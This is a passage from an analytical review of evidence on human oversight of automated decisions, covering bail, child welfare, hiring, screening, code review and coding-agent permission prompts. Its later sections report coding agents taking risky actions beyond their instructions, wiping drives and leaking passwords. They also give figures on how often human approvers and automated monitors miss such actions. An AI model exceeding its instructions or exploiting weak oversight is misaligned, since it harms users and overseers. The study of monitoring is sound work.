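However, much of this result comes from the score's strictness. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges without it required cash bail from about 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were charged with a new violent crime. If that is close to the share who would have committed one on release, a rule that requires bail from 36% is wrong about at least 31% of defendants. A judge who requires bail from 25% is wrong about at most 30%, even if none of the defendants she requires it from would have committed a violent crime. By this measure, the judges would have made fewer errors than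 the score even if they could not tell who was dangerous.

Ben-Michael and colleagues partly allowed for this by varying the relative weight of the two errors. The comparison became inconclusive when they gave much more weight to missed offences than to unnecessary bail, but it did not favour the score at any weighting they tried.

This makes the conflict with Angelova and colleagues' study of the mid-Atlantic city smaller than it looks. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant and asked who picked the safer defendants, which tests sensitivity. The Dane County analysis evaluated the score's recommendations as issued, so it also tested the criterion local officials built into them. A score could be better than a judge at ranking defendants by risk and still make more errors because its cutoff is too strict. A county considering full automation could change the cutoff fairly easily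 but could do little about a score that ranks people badly.

The small change in the judges' behaviour is also typical. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Recommendations can matter more in marginal cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. She found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. She suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant reoffends.

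### Child-welfare calls and wrong risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment with planted errors. When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculates from county records. An investigation is the default for the highest scores, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

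For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, so some families' scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been. They could then identify the wrong scores without knowing what would have happened to each child, which avoids much of the unseen-outcome problem.

The screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They still followed some of the wrong scores.

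The screeners had two sources of evidence that didn't depend on the faulty calculation. They had heard the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which the score did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which the fault did not affect. If a family with a long history of serious reports had a low score, the screener could see that something was wrong.

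This supports human review for faults of this kind. It is weaker evidence for review when a correctly calculated score is still wrong about a family, because the records and the score would then agree. The study also measured errors against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction, so a screener who moved closer to it was not necessarily making the best decision for the child.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

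*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers could choose a yellow applicant while green ones were available, and the researchers counted how often they did.

After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But among managers with similar pools of applicants, the more often a manager overruled the test, the sooner that manager's hires left. If the managers had mostly been spotting good applicants the test had underrated, their hires should have stayed longer.

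Firms sometimes hired a green applicant after first choosing a yellow one, which let Hoffman and colleagues study some of the applicants whom managers had initially passed over. These green applicants tended to stay longer than the yellow ones chosen ahead of them. The comparison includes only applicants who were eventually hired, and they may differ from those who never were.

Length of stay is also only one measure of a good employee. A manager might hire someone who is likely to leave early but works quickly or gets on well with customers. The researchers had output data for some workers and found no sign that overruling the test improved output, but they could not measure everything a manager might value. No firm in the study hired by test score alone, so the results suggest that managers should overrule the test less often but do not show that they should never overrule it.

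### Recruiters and gender balance

A person may check an AI's choices for reasons other than accuracy. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined whether recruiters made an AI's selections more balanced between women and men. They used 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the suggestions before searching the database themselves, or skip the suggestions. They did not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

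Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means the shares were equal, and a ratio of 0.8 means a woman was 20% less likely than a man to be contacted about a job. For the AI alone, they calculated the ratio as if Jobindex had contacted the people the AI ranked highest.

| How Jobindex chose the candidates | Women's chance of contact relative to men's |
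|---|---|
| AI alone (hypothetical) | 0.70 |
| Recruiter, skipping the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter, using the AI's list and her own searches | 0.85 |
| – candidates chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates found in her own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose a more balanced set of candidates than the AI even when they picked from its list, but the best balance came from the searches they did afterwards. Jobindex would have lost the benefit of those searches if it had asked recruiters only to approve or reject suggestions.

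Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiter and AI together are more than the sum of their parts. This is doubtful because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's own top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and an average of 0.70 over all vacancies, so the ratio must have been roughly 0.68 where recruiters didn't use it. The two sets of vacancies therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter got involved, and the advantage of using the list was only 0.04.

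The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, not just those qualified for the job. If more of the vacancies were for electricians than for nurses, the ratio would fall below 1 even if recruiters treated qualified women and men alike. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates the employers hired, so the study cannot show whether a more balanced list led to more balanced hiring. Better balance didn't seem to make the lists less relevant, as vacancies with more balanced lists had very slightly more positive replies from candidates.

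The balance varied considerably from month to month. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain the variation. The balance was also better among candidates whom recruiters contacted than among those whose details they had only glanced at. Both patterns would make sense if haste made selection less even, but the study did not test whether time spent per vacancy affected the balance.

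### Breast screening with fewer readings

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms.

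Unseen outcomes are less of a problem in cancer screening, because a cancer that radiologists miss usually becomes apparent later. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers that screening found and the number of readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

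| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a cancer screening trial that compared AI-supported reading with double reading, radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not show that AI support reduced it. It does show that the rate was no more than 20% higher, which is what the researchers had set out to establish.

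Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm. Screening would then have led to unnecessary treatment, but nobody knows how a cancer would have developed if doctors had left it alone.

MASAI compares AI-supported reading with double reading and does not test AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, so the trial can't show whether that radiologist improved on what the software would have decided. Showing that would have required a third group in which the software alone cleared the low-risk mammograms. The trial also can't separate the benefit of giving the riskiest cases a second reading from the benefit of showing radiologists the software's scores and marks.

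The trial is still encouraging evidence for selective review when an employer has too many cases. The insurer in the earlier example saved time by leaving most claims unchecked, which let the errors among them through. MASAI's radiologists read every mammogram at least once and did a second reading only for the cases most likely to need it. But the trial counted readings, and fewer readings do not necessarily mean more time per mammogram for each radiologist.

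### Whether extra information explains the results

A common explanation for these mixed results is that overrides help when the person has information the system lacks. The child-welfare study fits this explanation well, as does an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues that Angelova and colleagues cite. In that experiment, AI predictions made professional radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

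Extra information did not ensure that the bail judges and hiring managers made better decisions. Nearly all the judges had the same kind of report, with facts that the algorithm did not use, but most did worse than the algorithm. Managers could learn things about an applicant that the test did not measure, for example in an interview, but those who relied more on their own judgement made worse choices. Doctors learn far more about a patient than any written guideline covers, yet Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and others in which many physicians who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance.

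A better explanation for the difference is how well the facts reviewers act on distinguish the algorithm's errors from its correct assessments. If a family's records show years of serious reports, a low score is probably wrong, because that combination would rarely occur if the software were working. A missing telephone number is about as common among defendants the algorithm has assessed correctly as among those it has assessed wrongly, so a judge who acts on it will mostly overrule good recommendations. The stronger judges seem to have known which facts in the report were worth acting on.

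Dane County is a poor test of the explanation. The judges made fewer errors than the score, but much of their advantage could come from greater leniency, which requires no extra information about the defendant. MASAI can't test the explanation either, because the published comparison does not separate the cases in which a radiologist disagreed with the software.

The recruiters who checked the AI's suggestions in the Jobindex study may have helped because they could not see candidates' names or photographs. The AI learned from candidates' responses to earlier recommendations, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that it picked up biases from a time when recruiters could still see both. If they are right, hiding irrelevant information from reviewers can be as useful as giving them relevant information.

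Unseen outcomes also make it hard for reviewers to learn which cues to trust. A judge who detains a harmless man because he has no telephone never learns that he would have turned up for trial. If she releases a dangerous man, his next case will probably go to a colleague, so she can repeat either mistake for years without finding out. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released who went on to miss court or commit crimes. This would reveal mistaken releases, but not mistaken detentions.

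They also suggest adding the facts that the stronger judges use to the algorithm's inputs. If those facts can be recorded on a form, this might reduce misconduct in every judge's cases, including those of the 90% who now do worse than the algorithm. The best judges would also have less information that the algorithm lacks, and so less reason to overrule it.

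## Approval records and investigations of high-volume review

Angelova and colleagues needed randomly assigned cases and years of data on defendants' later conduct to find out whether bail judges improved on an algorithm. Most organisations have only their software's automatic records of which decisions a reviewer approved, how long she took and what she wrote. After a serious failure, they may also have an investigator's report. Both kinds of evidence come from real work, often at volumes that no experiment could reproduce, but they rarely include the right answer to each case.

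### What an approval rate can mean

Suppose the insurer's log shows that the examiner confirmed 970 of 1,000 recommendations and overruled 30. If e is the system's error rate, h her catch rate and f her false override rate, the share she overruled is

eh + (1 − e)f

which is 3% here. Very different reviewers could produce that figure. If the system made 30 errors and she overruled exactly those, she removed every error. If it made 100 errors and she overruled ten of them along with 20 right decisions, she raised the total from 100 to 110. The log would look the same.

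An approval rate is more informative when the insurer knows the system's error rate from another source, such as an audit of a random sample. The examiner can't have corrected more errors than she overruled decisions. If the audit finds that the system errs on 10% of claims, then by overruling 30 decisions she corrected at most 30% of the errors.

Timings can rule out careful review more easily than they can prove it. If a medical letter takes two minutes to read and the examiner decided in ten seconds, she did not read it all. If the file was open for ten minutes, she may have been reading it or doing something else. A detailed comment is good evidence that she looked at the case, but the lack of one doesn't show that she didn't, because she may have had nothing to add.

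### Reviewers who see more AI-written code

Software developers keep unusually complete records of their reviews. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on, approve or send back before anyone merges it. AI coding agents, which write code and carry out other steps on their own, now submit pull requests too.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in open-source projects. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews, using 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025.

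| Reviews of AI agents' code | Earlier | Later | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second halves |
| Median delay from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second halves |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenths |

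Approval rates are low because many reviews only comment, without approving the change or asking for a new version. About half the reviewers (52%) approved changes more often over time, 28% approved them less often, and the rest did not change. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code.

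Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have approved changes to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less after many uneventful approvals, like the complacent monitors in laboratory studies.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that if trust alone had grown, people would have approved more while inspecting as closely as before. This argument is weak because comments often point out faults, so a reviewer who finds fewer faults will write fewer comments even if she looks just as closely. Checking less is also not complacency if errors have become rarer, and the study did not measure code quality.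 Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents received updates during 2025 and that rising approval would be rational if the code improved.

Their other checks are inconclusive. In a statistical model, approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the date. However, a reviewer's later reviews also have later dates, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The typical pull request did not get smaller, but code of the same length can be better written. The fall in approval of human code is consistent with habituation to agents, but also with agents improving, or with developers giving agents the easy work and keeping the hard work.

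The longer delay somewhat supports the backlog explanation. However, the delay runs from submission to review, so it includes time a change spent in the queue. A reviewer could take 13.5 hours to respond yet spend less time reading than before. Reviewers whose delays grew were not significantly more likely to approve.

A comparison with other projects suggests that at least the drop in comments is not specific to AI code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of code, and the rate for code without traceable AI use fell to match the rate for code with it. Throughout the period, a second person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The typical rate for pull requests with traceable AI use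 was about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

Review logs also omit changes that nobody formally reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) used the same collection of agents' pull requests as Yu and colleagues and found that, in popular projects, 61% had no recorded review. The paper notes that maintainers may have inspected some of these without leaving a comment. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with an AI had no review or comment from anyone else. If some reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study began merging agents' code without recording a review, their approval rates would not reflect it.

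To find out which explanation is right, experts could re-examine a random sample of changes approved early and late, without knowing which were which. If a larger share of the late approvals were bad, reviewers had become too trusting. Otherwise, their greater trust was probably justified.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at one software company as the review workload rose sharply. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09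 times as many. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
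| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

People did not review less in total. For every 100 pull requests before the rise, there were about 310 afterwards. If the percentages in the table apply to those totals, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

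Reviewers don't seem to have reviewed AI code less thoroughly than other code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Volume therefore seems to explain the thinner review, although the company may not have applied its labels consistently.

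The extra output did not cause an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

Flat revert rates are evidence against a surge of failures that people quickly noticed and fixed by undoing the change, but they are much weaker evidence about defects that nobody noticed. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 changes had a serious defect before the rise, and developers found and reverted 20 of them. If 45 now have one, and developers still find and revert only 20 because fewer people read the code, the revert rate will be the same. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that they cannot rule out these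 problems. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert, and some faults take longer than a few weeks to appear.

He and colleagues counted pull requests that reverted earlier changes, not pull requests that were later reverted. A developer who undoes a colleague's faulty change therefore adds a revert to her own record. This makes little difference to the company's total, but it can make comparisons between groups misleading. For example, a low share of reverts among AI-labelled pull requests does not show that AI-written code rarely needed reverting.

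Even if quality held up, the study could not show whether human review was responsible. The code may have been good to begin with, the AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the human reviews the company dropped may never have prevented many faults. The company would have to merge a random sample of changes without human review to find out.

### How people answer permission prompts

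Coding agents also run commands on a developer's computer, for example to delete files or install software. Many ask for permission first. This is the strictest arrangement for review, but a long session can produce hundreds of requests.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some time switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions to the computer. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

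A high approval rate does not show that users were careless, since most requests were probably harmless. In OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, a second AI can review requests in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI, which is higher than the approval rate among Claude Code's users. Yet it refused 90% of the test cases in which an agent did something risky that went beyond its instructions.

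According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Users therefore don't approve everything, but the difference is poor evidence that they neglect the prompts. They may reject a plan because they want a different feature, while a request to run the usual tests rarely deserves rejection.

An experiment with known right answers is more informative than approval records. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the tester saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

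The testers knew they were being evaluated, but none of their own files were at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Testers with longer sessions may also have differed from the others, so repetition may not explain the whole fall from 17% to 5%. The published results omit how many safe commands the testers and the automated check each refused in this experiment.

A rough calculation shows when review this poor could still be worthwhile. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and reject 3% of safe ones. They would refuse about 220 safe commands for each dangerous one they stopped, so the prompts would reduce total harm only if letting a dangerous command through were at least 220 times as bad as refusing a safe one. If each wrong refusal wastes one minute, the dangerous command would have to cause a loss of about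 four hours, which a deleted database could easily exceed. But users would also have to answer about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stopped, which would take about ten hours at five seconds a prompt. The estimate combines testers' catch rate with real users' rejection rate, so it gives only a rough comparison of the losses.

The automated check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes any action that everyone overlooked. Anthropic conceded that the check was arguably worse for anyone who had been reviewing each action carefully.

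Some people who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising the agent. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. The figures do not show whether users intervene at the right moments.

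Developers themselves report approving some actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative, and people may misremember how they respond to something so routine. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The paper warns against software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow, because users may have given those approvals out of fatigue.

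### Prompts that leave out the evidence

Even a careful user may be unable to tell whether a request is safe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some agents ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Others show the command, which may not reveal what it does. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the same standard command in two projects. The command is harmless in one project and dangerous in the other because it runs code stored in each project, which the prompt doesn't display.

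The text of such a prompt appears equally often with safe and dangerous actions (a diagnosticity of 1), so reading it for longer would not help the user tell them apart. She would have to open the project and read the code, which could take longer than doing the task herself.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including cases where an agent wiped a whole drive or leaked passwords. They judged that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both. More often, the software around the agent failed to restrict what it could do (218 reports) or the AI model made a mistake (168).

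### Insurance claims refused in batches

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023, describes reviewers who had far less time than the examiner with 58 seconds. The investigation drew on internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination was not on Cigna's list of acceptable ones, the system marked the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signed the refusals in batches.

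Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with more than 4,800 hours at 58 seconds a claim. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 claims, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each one for 1.2 seconds.

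Cigna replied that the reporting was biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool that checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures, did not use AI, and helped the company pay doctors faster. It added that the check took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still receive a bill.

The timings are strong evidence that the doctors did not read patients' files, but they don't show how many refusals were wrong. If the list of acceptable combinations was accurate, most refusals may have been correct under Cigna's coverage rules. But signing everything has the same result as full automation, so the doctors would not have corrected any errors the list caused.

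The legal dispute is largely about whether a doctor made the decision at all. Cigna members sued in a federal court in California in July 2023, claiming that the company had promised them that a doctor would judge whether treatment was medically necessary, but had used an algorithm instead. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done. The case illustrates Green's worry that a human signature can make an automated decision look like a considered one.

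### A driver with little to do

The safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash had almost nothing to do except watch the road as the car drove itself, whereas Cigna's doctors had thousands of decisions to sign. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to prevent braking for false alarms, and relied on the driver to step in. The driver looked up from her phone about a second before the impact. The board concluded that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the collision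 or make it less severe.

The board also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. Uber had originally put two people in each test car but reduced this to one about five months before the crash. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber later restored the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

The investigation could not show whether a second person would have prevented the death. In Skitka's flight simulator, a second crew member made no significant difference to errors. But a second Uber employee might have discouraged the driver from watching television, a temptation that Skitka's students did not face.

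Review work can be tedious even when the pace is slow and reviewers don't have to watch continuously. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not see whether their corrections had any effect. The study did not measure how many errors the tutors missed.

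### What studying only failures leaves out

Investigations are useful for explaining how a particular check failed. The crash report traced the death to decisions about staffing, software and supervision that no approval log would contain. But investigations follow failures, so they cannot show how often the same arrangement works. The crash investigators had no comparable account of the occasions when a safety driver took the wheel in time.

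Collections of failures have the same limitation. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 80 of the 290 reports (28%) involved users who had let actions go ahead without prompts. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off, so if that were typical of all agents, a figure of about 28% would be expected even if prompts made no difference. This comparison doesn't show that prompts are useless, because the two percentages come from different products and periods, and many reports may not have mentioned the settings. To estimate the risk of switching off prompts, a researcher would need to know how many sessions of each kind ended without harm.

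Failures that become public are also atypical. People are more likely to report an agent that wiped a drive than one that introduced a small error into a spreadsheet, and more likely to investigate an insurer that spends 1.2 seconds on a claim than one that spends a minute. If reviewers who spend a minute on each claim also miss most of the errors, there may never be an investigation.

An organisation can avoid these problems by checking a random sample of its decisions, including approvals that nobody complained about. If the insurer rechecked 500 approved claims and found 20 wrong, it would know that about 4% of its approvals were mistaken. It could not learn this from its 97% approval rate or a count of complaints.

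## Trials of ways to improve review

A random audit can show the insurer how many wrong decisions its examiner misses, but not how to help her catch more. Some remedies direct her attention to the claims and documents that most need it. Others change her criterion for overruling the system or give her independent information about whether a decision is right. To judge any of them, the insurer has to look at both the wrong decisions she catches and the correct ones she overrules.

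### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An examiner who sees the system's recommendation to refuse before she opens the file may look for reasons to refuse as she reads. If she has to decide first, she forms an independent judgement to compare with the system's. Researchers call this requirement a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that makes people think at the moment of decision.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Of three other conditions, one made people decide before they saw the suggestion and then let them revise, one made them wait 30 seconds for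 it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design accepted its choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it immediately. But forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing design were right about 67% of the time and the others about 72%. At these rates, forcing would reduce accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. The AI alone, at 75%, would have been more accurate than every group. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs, so the figures do not isolate the effect of deciding first.

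Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested deciding first, with no other measure, using an AI that got steadily worse. In the study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the sound also didn't match its picture on the screen, which was another sign of a malfunction.

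The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than full automation while the AI was working well and better once it deteriorated. But in the last three blocks they also did worse than the judge-first group's own initial answers, whose accuracy stayed about the same throughout. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed some.

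In the last block, the judge-first group was right 52% of the time and the AI-first group 65%. Because the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, a judge-first physician who switched to the AI's answer always replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. These physicians switched often enough to fall below their unaided accuracy.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in first answers dropped before trust in the AI did, even though those answers were no worse. When an AI that a physician believes is 96% accurate repeatedly contradicts her, she may conclude that she is the one making mistakes. The AI-first group had not committed to an answer, so they may have felt the contradiction less.

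The experiment did not test this explanation, and the gap could be partly due to chance. With 24 people in each group, a simple comparison of the averages gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 points. The groups did about equally well over the whole session. An AI that gets everything wrong is also an extreme case, and Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect such a failure.

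*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a larger trial, using an AI without planted errors. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group consulted the AI before answering. The other answered first, pasted their answers into the AI and then revised them. The AI could also compare the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticise both.

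Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 82%, up from 75% for their initial answers. The AI alone scored about 87%. The three-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient's care.

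One possible reason is that the physicians' first answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had already seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. Many physicians in the judge-first group were therefore getting a less independent second opinion. An organisation that wants two separate judgements has to record both before the reviewer or the AI sees the other's.

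The AI performed about as well as the assisted physicians and better than the unassisted ones, so physicians in the trial could improve their scores mainly by taking good advice. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether consulting the AI first or second better protects physicians from bad advice. Consulting the AI second did sometimes lower physicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, which fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

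Deciding first also takes time. The judge-first group took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not significant. The gap was 92 seconds after Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. These cases took over ten minutes each. An examiner with 58 seconds per claim does not have time to decide every claim twice.

### Warnings and second opinions

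A general warning that the system makes mistakes mainly gives reviewers a reason to demand less evidence before overruling it, but doesn't help them choose which decisions to overrule. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not significantly reduce errors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues' first trial had shown that flawed advice misled even physicians with training in AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they tested a warning that varied from case to case. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical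 tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

Three AI models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the color of the light, according to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

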